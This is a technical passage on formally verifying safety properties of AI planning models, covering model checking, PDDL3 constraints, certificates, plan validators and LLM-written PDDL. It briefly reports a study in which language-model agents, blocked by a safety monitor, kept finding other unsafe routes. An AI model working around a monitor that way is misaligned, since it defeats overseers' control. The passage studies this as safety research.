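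The mistake produces only false alarms, but those are what the method is supposed to prevent. The check still catches every violation, because the whole run is one of its own suffixes, so any run that violates φ also satisfies F(¬φ).

The correct version applies the requirement to the whole run. The model checker should look on M′ for a run that satisfies

¬φ ∧ F(g)

so the property to verify is ¬(¬φ ∧ F(g)), or equivalently F(g) ⇒ φ. This also matches Shrinah and Eder's own definition of a counterexample, which requires the plan as a whole to violate the property.

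The oven example gives the right result either way. It substitutes the full formula G(¬Error) for p, which turns F(¬p) into F(F(Error)). The extra F is redundant, because "at some point it will be true that at some point there is an error" means the same as "at some point there is an error". This holds for every property of the form G(p), where p is a condition on single states, but not for φ.

The rover query ¬drill U uplink is an instance of the correct version. When the uplink is also the goal, the query implies F(g), because it requires an uplink.

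PDDL3, the version of the planning language with conditions on whole sequences of states, has a ready-made operator for such requirements, *sometime-before*. In the LTL translation that Bauer and Haslum give, "sometime before b, a" becomes

¬b W (¬b ∧ a)

where W is "weak until". It works like U, except that the event on the right need never happen as long as the condition on the left holds forever. A run with no uplink at all therefore meets the requirement. The second ¬b makes the order strict, so drilling in the same state as the uplink is too late.

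A search can no longer check this with one bit. For the rover, it has to distinguish three situations: neither event has happened yet, drilling came first, or an uplink came before drilling. Once the run is in either of the last two, it stays there. The search can track this with a small *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the run one state at a time. It reports a counterexample if it reaches the goal with the automaton in the third situation. Bauer and Haslum note that the automaton can be exponentially large in the size of the formula, but that once it is built, the time to process each new state doesn't depend on the length of the run so far.

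Requirements about order are another reason to prefer the guard. On M′, the pattern F(g) ⇒ φ works for any such requirement, because the run ends at the goal and φ can't concern anything later. On the unmodified M, φ would also cover what happens after the goal, so the engineer would have to write the cut-off point into the formula for each requirement.

### The beginning and end of a run in Spin and NuSMV

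The guard stops every run of M′ that reaches the goal, but standard LTL and the algorithms in most model checkers are defined for infinite runs. Whether the check works therefore depends on how the tool handles a run that stops.

According to the Promela manual, Spin extends a run that stops by repeating its last state forever, as if a transition led from that state back to itself. The counterexample from the second oven becomes S0, S2, S3, S3, S3, and so on. This repetition, called *stuttering*, changes nothing here because repeating S3 adds no new error or goal.

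Planning researchers often read plans in the same way. Bauer and Haslum consider this reasonable because classical planning assumes that only the plan's actions change the world, so nothing changes after the last one. They also prove that a formula without the operator X ("next") is true of the infinite version of a run exactly when it is true of the finite original. This holds for U because if q ever becomes true in the infinite version, it must already be true by the last real state, since every later state is a copy of that one. F and G can both be written with U, so the result also covers them, and therefore every formula above.

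This argument doesn't cover requirements with "next". Suppose a rover must switch off its radio in the step after each uplink, and the plan stops at an uplink with the radio still on. If the last state is treated as repeating forever, the radio is still on in the "next" state and the plan violates the requirement. Bauer and Haslum describe another reading, "weak next", in which the requirement applies only if there is a next state, so the plan doesn't violate it. The engineer has to decide which reading is meant, because otherwise the tool's default will apply.

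Spin users have another reason to avoid "next" (X). According to the Promela manual, they have to compile Spin with a special option to get the operator, and formulas containing it can invalidate partial order reduction, one of Spin's main shortcuts, which avoids trying every order of steps that don't affect each other. Because p′ doesn't contain X, it is safe to use with this shortcut.

*Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* describes another solution, for Spot, a software library for LTL and automata. Spot adds an artificial fact called "alive", which is true at the start and later becomes false for good. It rewrites the formula so that its operators must be satisfied while "alive" is true. This marks the end of the run explicitly instead of repeating the last state.

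The check can also go wrong at the start of a run. Spin evaluates a never claim before the system takes its first step, which is right for this check because a violation in s₀ makes every plan unsafe. But some Promela models set their starting values in a start-up process. Spin then evaluates the claim before that process has run, when the variables may still have their default value of zero, as in the Promela manual's example. A rover that must never have less than 10 units of power would appear to have none, so the claim would record a violation and Spin would return every plan as unsafe. The manual's remedy is to begin the claim with a step that tests nothing, so that the start-up process can run first.

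Handling the end of a run takes more care in NuSMV, whose input language describes which state may follow which. Adding ¬g to every guard leaves every goal state with no successor. According to the NuSMV tutorial, such a state is a deadlock, and deadlocks can make some specifications vacuously true.

If a tool considers only infinite runs, it ignores every run that stops at the goal, and those are the only runs that can break p′. F(g) is then false for every remaining run, so p′ holds and the tool declares the second oven safe, although it allows an unsafe plan. Giving each goal state a transition back to itself fixes this and has the same effect as Spin's stuttering. Some translations already do this, because they keep the state unchanged whenever no action is possible. The verdict is correct even without loops at dead ends such as S2 in the first oven, because runs that stop there never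 reach the goal and so can't break p′.

Engineers can test for the problem with a function, described in NuSMV's *Check for Transition Relation Totality*, that checks whether every state has at least one successor. Magnago (2020), in *nuXmv debugging models*, demonstrates this check on a two-variable model in nuXmv, a newer tool based on NuSMV. One rule requires x to become 0 whenever x is 2, and another requires x to become 1 whenever y is a. When x is 2 and y is a, both rules apply and no next value of x can satisfy them, so the tool reports this state as a deadlock. The same check should also find a deadlock in an M′ without the loops, though the state it reports may be a dead end instead of a goal state.

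Running the reachability check from the first step on both M and M′ is a more direct test. The guard can't make a reachable goal unreachable, because it only takes effect once the goal holds. If the tool finds a run to the goal in M but reports none in M′, it is ignoring the runs that stop, and a "safe" verdict on p′ would be meaningless.

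## The case for writing the safety property into the planning task

PDDL3 lets a modeller put conditions, called *state trajectory constraints*, on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. With them, a planner can handle a safety requirement without a model checker. If the modeller adds the requirement to the planning task, the planner returns only plans that meet it. Adding the negation instead makes the planner search for an unsafe plan, and if none exists, the model is safe for that goal.

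### How a planner keeps track of a constraint

An ordinary planner accepts only a condition on the last state as its goal. Before such a planner can work with a constraint, a program has to *compile it away*. The program adds facts to the model that record what has happened so far, and makes the goal depend on them. For three of the most useful constraints, a single extra fact is enough. Bauer and Haslum give the LTL formulas:

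| Constraint | LTL formula | Extra fact | Goal also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | G(p) | *broken*: becomes true when p fails and stays true | *broken* is false |
| sometime q | F(q) | *seen*: becomes true when q holds and stays true | *seen* is true |
| sometime-after a b | G(a ⇒ F(b)) | *owed*: becomes true when a holds without b, and false when b holds | *owed* is false |

Take a spacecraft with a camera, a recorder and a radio, the three devices in an example by Shrinah and Eder. Suppose that its power supply can't feed the recorder and the radio at once, so the two must never be on together. Both are off at the start, the goal is to have sent a photo, and the model has five actions:

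| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| StartRecorder | radio off | recorder on |
| TakePhoto | recorder on | photo stored |
| StopRecorder | recorder on | recorder off |
| StartRadio | none | radio on |
| Send | radio on, photo stored | photo sent |

StartRadio should require the recorder to be off, but the modeller forgot that precondition, so the shortest plans skip StopRecorder. One of them is ⟨StartRecorder, TakePhoto, StartRadio, Send⟩, which turns the radio on while the recorder is still running. The safe plan has five actions, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will never return it.

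Now the modeller adds the constraint that the radio and the recorder must never both be on. The compilation introduces the fact *broken*, false at the start, and gives StartRadio a *conditional effect*, one that happens only under a stated condition. If the recorder is on, StartRadio also makes *broken* true. The new goal is "photo sent, and *broken* is false". The four-action plan still sends the photo, but it leaves *broken* true, so it is no longer a valid plan. The planner has to stop the recorder before starting the radio.

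PDDL evaluates the condition of a conditional effect in the state before the action, so the condition has to describe the states from which the action will lead to a violation. For StartRadio, these are the states with the recorder on. If a compiler simply added "if both are on, make *broken* true" to every action, it would miss the violation when StartRadio happens, because the radio is still off before that action. It would record the violation one action late, during Send, and it would never record a violation that first occurs in the last state.

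More complex constraints need a full automaton. Shrinah and Eder use an algorithm that Edelkamp, Jabbar and Nazih published in 2006. The algorithm translates the constraint into a finite automaton and adds predicates and conditional effects that simulate the automaton while the plan runs. The goal then also requires the automaton to end in an accepting state. In the spacecraft example, the automaton has two states, and *broken* records the current one.

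PDDL3 limits the size of the compiled model by forbidding modellers to nest one temporal operator inside another. Bauer and Haslum note that the compiled model is therefore only polynomially larger than the original, whereas an automaton for an arbitrary LTL formula can be exponentially large. The restriction also rules out some natural requirements. In one of Bauer and Haslum's examples, a passenger who boards an elevator to go up must travel only upwards until reaching the right floor. Their formula puts an "until" inside an "always", which PDDL3 does not allow.

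Some planners use *progression*, which rewrites the constraint formula after each state instead of compiling it into the model. G(p) stays unchanged as long as p holds, but becomes "false" if p fails, and the planner then abandons that sequence. Progression needs no changes to the model, but the rewritten formula can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Compiling the constraint also lets the planner's heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, take the constraint into account.

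The drawback of compilation is that the planner may keep exploring a sequence that can no longer succeed. Once *broken* is true, nothing can make it false again, but the planner may not detect this. Bauer and Haslum propose running a second automaton alongside the first to detect such dead ends.

### Making unsafe plans impossible to return

In their 2018 preprint, Shrinah and Eder call a model *inherently safe* if it contains the safety property as a constraint. StartRadio still lacks its precondition in such a model, but no sound planner can return a plan that violates the safety property as a result.

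A safety constraint written into the planning task applies to each problem as it comes up, including goals that nobody foresaw, such as those that NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite set for itself when it detected a flood. The other methods examine a model before use, and their results hold only for the initial states and goals that someone checked. A modeller can also write the constraint with variables. In Bauer and Haslum's elevator example, a single formula states that no VIP may be left waiting while a non-VIP boards on the same floor. It covers every passenger, elevator and floor, whereas checks on a grounded model cover only the objects that the engineer has listed.

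The guarantee also requires only that the planner be sound for the compiled task. The planner need not avoid wasteful plans, because a violation during a detour makes *broken* true like any other violation. It need not be complete either, because overlooking some plans doesn't make the plans it returns unsafe.

Yet Shrinah and Eder warn that an inherently safe model hides its errors. In the spacecraft example, the planner now returns a sensible five-action plan, so nobody has a reason to check StartRadio. If another team reuses the actions with a planner that doesn't support constraints, the unsafe plan comes back.

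The hidden error can also do harm during execution. Suppose StopRecorder fails and the recorder keeps running. An executive that checks each action's precondition before carrying it out would stop at StartRadio if the model included the precondition. With the faulty model, it turns the radio on while the recorder is still running, even though the plan itself was safe.

An "always" constraint could also leave drilling equipment without a plan to recover from a fault, because the constraint covers every state of the plan, including the initial one. If a fault has left both devices on, every plan from that state starts with a violation, so the planner cannot return any plan, even if the single action StopRecorder would fix the problem.

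The modeller could replace "always" with a *sometime-after* constraint, requiring that any state with both devices on be followed by one in which they are not both on. This allows recovery, but it also lets the planner turn both on, as long as it turns one off before the plan ends. If the modeller instead corrects StartRadio's precondition, the planner can't cause a violation from a safe state but can still use StopRecorder to end one.

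For an "always" constraint, a compiler could insert such preconditions automatically by forbidding each action in the states from which it would lead to a violation. In the example, it would add "recorder off" to StartRadio, as a careful modeller would have done, and this would repair the fault. But a compiler can enforce only the stated property. If StartRadio's precondition was missing because the modeller misread the radio's manual, other conditions from the same page may be missing too, and an engineer who sees the unsafe plan is far more likely to go back and check for them.

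Constraints can also contain mistakes. Bauer and Haslum give a pair that looks harmless: after every state where p holds there must be one where it doesn't, and after every state where it doesn't there must be one where it does. Only an endless alternation satisfies both, so a modeller who adds the pair gets no finite plans for any goal. Modellers can test for such contradictions before planning starts. The test can take exponential time, but that time depends only on the size of the formula, not on the rest of the planning problem.

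### Asking a planner for an unsafe plan

The other use of constraints is to find errors instead of working around them. In a forerunner of this approach, Albarghouthi, Baier and McIlraith proposed in 2009 using planners to verify systems in general. They translate the system into a planning domain and make the violation the goal, so any plan is a counterexample. Applied to a planning model, this amounts to unconstrained verification, because it does not include the goal that the real planner will pursue.

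Shrinah and Eder keep the original goal and add violation of the safety property as a constraint. They first run the planner on the unmodified problem to check that the goal is reachable. Then they compile the negated safety property into the model and run the planner again. Any plan it finds reaches the goal and violates the property. If an exhaustive search finds none, every plan for this goal is safe.

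The negation of "always p" is "sometime not p". Its extra fact *seen* becomes true exactly when *broken* did, so the compiled actions of the spacecraft model stay the same and only the goal changes, to "photo sent, and *broken* is true". The planner can now return ⟨StartRecorder, TakePhoto, StartRadio, Send⟩, and the engineer can see which step is wrong. Once StartRadio requires the recorder to be off, nothing can make *broken* true, so the planner fails to find a plan.

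Negation is less convenient for other properties. The negation of *sometime-after a b* is that a holds at some point and b never holds from then on, written in LTL as F(a ∧ G(¬b)). This formula has one temporal operator inside another, so an engineer can't enter it directly in PDDL3 and has to build the automaton from the LTL formula.

Unlike a model checker, a planner can read the domain model in the language it was written in. To use Spin, Shrinah and Eder had to translate their model from PDDL into Promela, and they point out that the results hold only if the translation is right, which they did not verify. With a planner, only the constraint needs translating.

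Shrinah and Eder tried the method with the planner MIPS-XXL on a simplified version of the cave-diving domain from the 2014 planning competition. A diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim and each photo. The safety property requires that a diver who is under water and away from the entrance always has a full tank, either in hand or at the same location. When the goal was only to photograph the first location, the planner returned an unsafe plan in which the diver prepares two tanks, enters the water, swims to the location and takes the photo. The competition's goals also require the diver to leave the water. When the goal included this condition, MIPS-XXL searched exhaustively and found no unsafe plan.

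### Plans that pass the goal and return to it

The planner version lacks the guard ¬g, which stops every run in the model-checking version at its first goal state. Shrinah and Eder describe adding predicates and conditional effects to the model, but no preconditions. So the planner can continue after reaching the goal, as long as the goal holds at the end.

In the repaired second oven, StartOven requires a closed door, but the oven can still go from the heated state S3 to S4, where Error holds. If it can also return from S4 to S3, the sequence S0, S1, S3, S4, S3 contains an error and ends in a goal state, so it solves the compiled task. The guarded check classifies this model as safe, because the only plan that stops as soon as Heat holds is S0, S1, S3. Without the guard, the planner reports the oven as unsafe because of the longer sequence, which a planner that stops once the goal holds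 would never return.

The omission produces false alarms but no missed faults. Plans that stop at their first goal state are still among the candidates, so if an exhaustive search finds no unsafe plan, all of those plans are safe. However, the method was designed to avoid false alarms.

Shrinah and Eder's results don't show whether the PDDL files behind their experiments contain a guard. The cave-diving result would be the same with or without one. A diver who has run out of oxygen away from the entrance can't leave the water, so no plan that ends with the diver outside can include such a state, before or after the photo.

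Their synthetic benchmark is more informative. It has a counter that actions can raise or lower by one, and the goal is to reach 14. In some versions the error is at a higher value, such as 15. Without a guard, a planner could count up to 15 and back down to 14, which would be unsafe under the published description. Shrinah and Eder report that MIPS-XXL behaved broadly like Spin, which found no counterexample in these versions. This suggests that the files have a guard. But they compared the number of states searched, and an unguarded planner would also have to search many states before finding the longer plan.

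Adding the guard to the PDDL model is simple because it is one more precondition for each action. The extra fact must be up to date in the goal state, because no later action can update it. A compilation that records violations one action late would miss any error that first occurs at the goal, such as the oven starting to heat with its door open.

An engineer who prefers not to change the preconditions can get most of the guard's benefit from a different constraint. Instead of "sometime not p", the task can require *sometime-before g (not p)*, which means p must fail in some state before g first holds. The oven's detour through S4 does not satisfy this constraint, because Heat has already held by then. The constraint also misses violations that first occur in the goal state, so the guard is still the better solution.

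### Incomplete planners

An inherently safe model needs a sound planner, while the search for an unsafe plan needs a complete one. Many planners are incomplete because they discard unpromising actions or keep only a few of the states they find, to solve large problems quickly. An unsafe plan may exist even if such a planner fails to find one.

In 2018 Shrinah and Eder claimed that an incomplete planner is sufficient for verification if the same planner is later used in operation. The idea is attractive because a planner that cannot find the unsafe plans can hardly return one during operation, and the plans that another planner might find don't matter.

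The argument fails because the check changes the task that the planner solves. It adds a fact, several effects and a new goal condition, and an incomplete planner's search depends on all of these. The planner can therefore miss an unsafe plan in the modified task but find the same plan in the original.

For example, a rover has to reach a target without ever tilting dangerously. From the start, it can drive to a plain or into a crater. The crater tilts the rover dangerously and has no way out. From the plain, the rover can drive onto a steep slope, which also tilts it dangerously, and from there to the target. The planner is greedy. At each step it chooses the action that makes the most goal conditions true, taking the first on its list if there is a tie, and it never backtracks.

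During the check, the goal has two conditions, "at the target" and "*broken* is true". Driving into the crater satisfies the second immediately, while driving to the plain satisfies neither. The planner therefore chooses the crater, gets stuck and reports that it has found no plan, so the engineer concludes that the model is safe.

In operation, the only condition is "at the target". Neither first step satisfies it, so the planner takes the first action on its list. If that action is the drive to the plain, the planner then adds the drive over the slope to the target and returns an unsafe plan, even though the same planner with the same settings had just "verified" the model.

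Real planners are more sophisticated than this one, but the same thing can happen to any planner whose incompleteness depends on heuristics. It can also happen to a planner that would be complete with enough time and memory. The extra fact can double the number of states, so a search that finishes on the original task may run out of memory on the modified one.

An incomplete planner is still useful for finding faults, because any unsafe plan it returns is evidence against the model, but its failure to find one is uninformative. In their experiments, Shrinah and Eder ran MIPS-XXL with breadth-first search, which will find a plan for a finite model if one exists and the search is allowed to finish.

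### Certifying that no unsafe plan exists

A planner that is complete in theory can still have a bug that makes it miss existing plans, as Madagascar did in Abdulaziz and Kurz's tests. Such a bug is a nuisance in ordinary planning, but when someone uses the planner to look for unsafe plans, it produces a false "safe" verdict.

If the planner returns a plan, the engineer or a plan validator can easily check step by step that it reaches the goal and violates the property. If the planner reports that no plan exists, it would have to supply other evidence for a separate program to check, called an *unsolvability certificate*.

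One kind of certificate is a set of states that includes the initial state, has no actions leading out of it, and contains no state that satisfies the goal. A plan would have to leave this set to reach the goal, so no plan exists. The program that checks the certificate only has to confirm these three properties, without repeating the planner's search.

For the repaired spacecraft model, the set of all states in which *broken* is false is sufficient. It contains the initial state. No action leads out of the set, because only StartRadio with the recorder on could make *broken* true, and StartRadio now requires the recorder to be off. No state in the set satisfies the modified goal, which requires *broken* to be true.

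The set for the first oven is slightly different because its error state S2 is still reachable. It contains S0, S1 and S3 with *broken* false, and S2 with *broken* true. With the guard in place, no action leads out of S3, and S2 is a dead end. None of the four states satisfies both Heat and *broken*. The certificate shows that an error is possible but that no plan for heating the oven contains one.

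Certificates are not always this short. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, for most relevant kinds of planning, a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the size of the task unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect. However, Eriksson and colleagues have designed certificates that can stay short for large classes of classical planning problems.

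Wang and Abdulaziz deal with temporal planning, in which actions take time. Existing temporal planners would need substantial changes to their algorithms to produce short certificates, so Wang and Abdulaziz use a model checker instead. One program encodes the planning problem as a network of timed automata. An efficient model checker then searches the network and outputs a certificate, which a third program checks.

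The model checker can be complicated, because the third program checks its output and would catch a mistake in its search. There is no such check on the encoding, so if the encoding is wrong, the certificate may be a correct proof about a different problem. The encoding is also complicated, because a planning language can require a condition to hold throughout an action, such as light during the repair of a fuse, and the common kinds of timed automata can't express this directly. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify both the encoding and the program that carries it out. The certificate checker, which Wimmer and von Mutius had built earlier, is also formally verified.

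The running example is the cellar puzzle with the match and the fuses. If the match burns too briefly for both repairs, the system is meant to produce a proof that no plan exists, so that nobody has to take that result on trust.

In principle the same system could certify a "safe" verdict, with the modified safety task as its input. Its actions cannot have conditional effects, so an engineer would have to split StartRadio into two actions, one that applies when the recorder is on and also makes *broken* true, and one that applies when it is off. Preconditions on facts can only require facts to be true, so the second action would need a separate fact for "recorder off". The problem must also already be grounded, the program that does the grounding is not verified, and numeric quantities must be whole numbers within finite bounds. The certificate would cover only the task as the engineer wrote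 it, so a mistake in compiling the safety property, such as recording violations one action late, would go unnoticed.

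## The case for checking each plan as it is made

A spacecraft or drilling rig executes one plan at a time, and an unsafe plan does no damage if no planner returns it. On this view, there is little reason to search a whole domain model for unsafe plans, because a program can check each plan the planner returns before anyone carries it out.

The check also takes little computation. A plan with n actions passes through n + 1 states, so a program can follow the plan and test every state. Behnke, Höller and Biundo note in *This Is a Solution! (... But Is It Though?)* that verifying a classical plan is in the complexity class P, so the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input. By contrast, Havelund and colleagues could not search the whole Earth Observer 1 model.

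The plan's source also matters little, whether it is an incomplete planner, a planner with bugs, or a human. Nobody has to list goals and initial states in advance, because each plan comes with its own.

### Replaying a plan

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a validator they built for the third International Planning Competition to check several thousand plans. For a plan without durations, VAL starts from the initial state and tests whether the first action's precondition holds. If it does, VAL applies the action's effects to get the next state, then repeats the process with the next action. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. The plan is invalid if any test fails.

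Howey and colleagues call the resulting sequence of states the *trace* and note that an executable plan has exactly one. A safety property is therefore simply true or false of the plan, and there is nothing to search for. This is the trace of the unsafe spacecraft plan, in which the recorder and the radio must never be on together:

| Action | Recorder | Radio | Photo | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
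| (start) | off | off | none | yes |
| StartRecorder | on | off | none | yes |
| TakePhoto | on | off | stored | yes |
| StartRadio | on | on | stored | no |
| Send | on | on | sent | no |

A validator given only the domain model and the goal would accept this plan, so the input must also include the safety property, for example as a PDDL3 constraint. VAL's download page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists such constraints as a feature of version 4.1, from May 2006. Checking a requirement about order, such as "no uplink before drilling", also takes one pass over the trace, using a small automaton.

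Replay is harder when quantities change continuously, as a battery's charge does. Howey and colleagues give the example of a plan that must keep t⁴ − 3t + 1 above zero for all times t between 0 and 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. A validator that tested only the end points would accept the plan, so VAL must check whether the curve crosses zero in between, which it can do for polynomials. For conditions that are too complex, VAL has an option to assume they hold, and the plan is then valid only under that assumption.

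A validator can also have bugs, and the dangerous ones let a faulty plan through. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepts and correct plans that make it crash. Their own definition of a valid plan, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL. They proved that their validator, which runs about as fast as VAL, implements this definition. But it supports neither trajectory constraints nor actions with durations, so a safety property would need a separate check.

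### When the plan's actions are not the only changes

A plan has a single trace only if nothing except its own actions changes the world. If ships can cross a robot's path, the same plan may have both safe and unsafe traces, so checking it requires searching for an unsafe one.

Shrinah and Eder describe how Goldman, Kuter and Schneider (2012) gave a classical planner a planning problem and one plan for it, then used the planner to search for a counterexample to that plan. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* cites their work as an example of using a planner to find errors in plans made by humans.

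*On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) describes a search of this kind in detail. In one example, an underwater vehicle has to collect a sample and return. It moves from cell to cell on a grid, and ships it does not control can move along some of the cells. A ship that enters the vehicle's cell destroys the vehicle. A plan is *robust* if it succeeds however the ships move and however many moves they make between two of the vehicle's actions.

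To test a plan, Chrpa and Karpas construct a new planning task in which the planner controls the ships. Extra facts keep the vehicle's actions in their original order, but the planner may insert ship movements anywhere. The new goal is to take a special action, which becomes available as soon as the vehicle's next action is impossible, or if the original goal is false after the last one. Any plan for the new task is therefore a way to make the original plan fail, and if there is none, the original plan is robust. To check a safety property p as well, an engineer could add another such action, available whenever p fails.

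This removes much of the computational advantage. Chrpa and Karpas prove that deciding whether a plan is robust is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as finding a classical plan. To approve a robust plan, the planner must also show that no counterexample exists, and *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* observes that few planners, if any, are as fast on unsolvable tasks as on solvable ones. Chrpa and Karpas also offer a polynomial-time test that rejects some robust plans but never accepts one that isn't robust, which is the safer kind of error.

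### Producing plans that test a requirement

Before a mission, engineers have no plans to replay, so they have to obtain some. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, report that engineers at NASA Ames tested planning models by hand, relying on their own expertise, with no guarantee of coverage. The tests covered *flight rules*, such as the rule that a rover must have all its instruments stored while it moves. PDVer takes a rule written in LTL and generates extra planning constraints, so that the planner produces the test plans.

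A random plan may not test a rule at all. If the rover never moves, the rule about stored instruments holds only vacuously. Raimondi and colleagues address this with MC/DC, a criterion that tests of the most critical aviation software must satisfy. The tests must show that each elementary condition can change the outcome of a decision by itself. For the decision "a or b", three tests are enough: only a is true, only b is true, and neither is true. The first and third tests differ only in a, and their outcomes differ, so they show that a can change the outcome by itself.

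PDVer applies the same idea to whole sequences of states. A plan is an adequate test of a condition a in a requirement φ if the plan satisfies φ, but changing the values of a alone along the plan could make φ false. A *trap formula* describes exactly these plans. For the flight rule G(moving ⇒ stored), their derivation rules give this trap formula for the condition *stored*:

G(moving ⇒ stored) ∧ F(moving ∧ stored)

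So the plan has to obey the rule throughout, and at some point the rover has to move with its instruments stored, because moving without storing them would break the rule. A plan in which the rover never moves no longer qualifies.

If the planner finds such a plan, the model allows the rover to follow the rule while moving, but it may also allow another plan that breaks the rule. Checking for violations requires a negative test, which describes unwanted behaviour and for which the planner should find no plan. Applying the derivation rules to the negated flight rule gives F(moving ∧ ¬stored), whichever of the two conditions is under test. With the original goal still in the task, this is the same search for an unsafe plan that Shrinah and Eder later carried out with a planner.

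Shrinah and Eder still object that PDVer ignores how the tested property interacts with the planning goal, because a planner might reach the goal by a route that never exercises the constraint. This objection is hard to reconcile with Raimondi and colleagues' description of PDVer, which adds the constraints to the original files, so that a sound planner can return only plans that satisfy both the constraints and the goal. A more serious weakness, which Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge, is that passing a negative test proves nothing if the planner is incomplete.

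Raimondi and colleagues tried PDVer on the Rovers domain from the fifth planning competition, using the planner MIPS-XXL. One requirement was that if the rover is at a waypoint, it will eventually have a rock analysis for that waypoint. The generated test covered all waypoints at once, and the planner found no plan. They attribute this to the planning problem, which doesn't let the rover visit every waypoint. However, the constraint printed in their paper requires the rover to be at none of the waypoints, which is impossible if a rover is always at one of them. When they replaced the waypoint variable with a single waypoint that the rover does visit, the planner found a plan.

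Another test required the rover to eventually transmit any soil analysis it had, and failed because the problem contained no soil to analyse at the relevant waypoint. None of the three tests revealed a fault in the domain model, and the two failures came from the particular problem or the form of the test. The extra constraints didn't noticeably slow the planner down. However, all three tests concerned something that should eventually happen, so they don't show how well the tool finds violations of safety properties.

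### Plans and problems written by language models

Checking individual plans is especially attractive when a language model writes them, because there may be no domain model to verify beforehand. A validator still needs a formal description to check against. If a language model also writes that description, errors in it can make the check unreliable.

*Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark with three simple domains, tests the translation of planning problem descriptions into PDDL. It reports that GPT-4o's translations were valid and seemingly correct in 94.4 percent of cases, but that only 24.8 percent were actually correct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and give a range of 24.8 to 34.2 percent for one benchmark. They consider specification the bottleneck in verifying such plans. For example, if the translation of the spacecraft task has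 "photo stored" as its goal instead of "photo sent", a validator will accept a plan that never sends the photo.

Feedback from a planner improves the translations. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write problem files for 13 domains. If a file could not be parsed or solved, the model received the error messages and had up to five attempts to repair it. Without fine-tuning, the small model Llama 3.1-8B produced files that parsed in 76.3 percent of cases, and the planner could solve only 9.7 percent of those. Fine-tuning raised the share of parsed files that could be solved to 80.1 percent, and the repair loop raised it to 80.7 percent.

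A solvable problem can still be the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery task that was unsolvable because the model had left out a connection between two locations, and the feedback led it to add the missing fact. But adding a road that doesn't exist could also make an unsolvable task solvable, and the planner would report no further error. So Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with plans for the correct problem. After training and repair, the outcomes agreed in 81.2 percent of cases.

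Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, went further and had the language model translate the plan itself for a model checker. Given a task and a plan in English, the model wrote an input file for NuSMV, with a true-or-false variable for each fact and a counter to keep the actions in order. It also wrote the property F(goal), which means that the goal is eventually reached. They tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, where the only task was to decide whether each plan was valid.

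GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict in 95.9 percent of cases, not counting the 6.9 percent of outputs that gave no verdict. GPT-4o's did so in 52.1 percent, with no verdict for 34.6 percent. But when GPT-5 judged the plans directly, without a model checker, it was right 99.6 percent of the time, always gave a verdict and took about a third as long. Ramani and colleagues argue that direct judgements lack formal guarantees. However, the model checker's guarantee applies only to the translation, and they found translations that passed without fully reflecting the original plan.

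F(goal) is also weaker than the usual definition of a plan, because it is true even if a later action undoes the goal. If the translation skips an action whose precondition fails, an impossible plan could also pass, whereas VAL would reject it. Ramani and colleagues tested only whether plans reach their goals, so their figures don't measure how well the method detects unsafe states along the way.

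### After the verdict

Suppose the spacecraft already has a photo stored and the recorder is off. The planner returns ⟨StartRadio, Send⟩, which correctly passes the check. The next day, the task is to take a new photo, and the planner returns the unsafe four-action plan from the same domain model. The first check could not have revealed the flaw, because StartRadio's missing precondition made no difference to the first plan.

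The second check catches the fault, and an engineer who traces the violation back to StartRadio can correct the model, but there may be nobody on board to do that. The spacecraft then needs another plan, and running the same planner again on the same problem may produce the same one. Excluding the rejected plan is not enough, because the model allows one other four-action plan, in which the radio starts before the photo is taken, and it is just as unsafe. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would return both before trying anything longer.

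VAL can help a human planner through such a cycle. When an action's precondition fails, VAL reports which facts would have to be different, so that the human can revise the plan and try again. This advice applies only to the plan, and the domain model stays the same.

Language-model agents can run into a similar problem when a monitor blocks their unsafe actions one at a time. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions on the benchmark τ-Bench. Even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they kept finding other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from one unreplicated study.

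## Which plans a "safe" verdict covers

A goal-constrained check that finds no counterexample approves a group of plans before a planner produces any of them, whereas a validator approves one plan at a time. Shrinah and Eder (2018) defined this group incorrectly in *Goal-constrained planning domain model formal verification of safety properties*. They changed the definition in 2020, but it still doesn't match what their proof supports.

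### An inference that needed correcting

As the first oven example showed, the 2018 proof's conclusion that p holds in every run is too strong. The argument supports it only for runs that reach the goal. The error is inferring that every run reaches the goal from the fact that some run does.

Part of the trouble is what the symbol π stands for. The paper introduces it as a name for a plan and concludes, in words, that p is "always true for all possible plans". Taken literally, this is correct, because every plan reaches the goal by definition. But the proof relies on a reachability check, which would be unnecessary if π stood only for plans. If π stands for any run, the conclusion is false. The 2018 argument for using a planner instead of a model checker contains the same step.

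The version that Shrinah and Eder presented at the European Starting AI Researchers' Symposium in 2020 corrects the conclusion. A designer who relied on the 2018 formula would have believed that nobody could start the first oven with its door open. The 2020 formula does not cover that run, because the run never heats the oven.

### A detour through the error state

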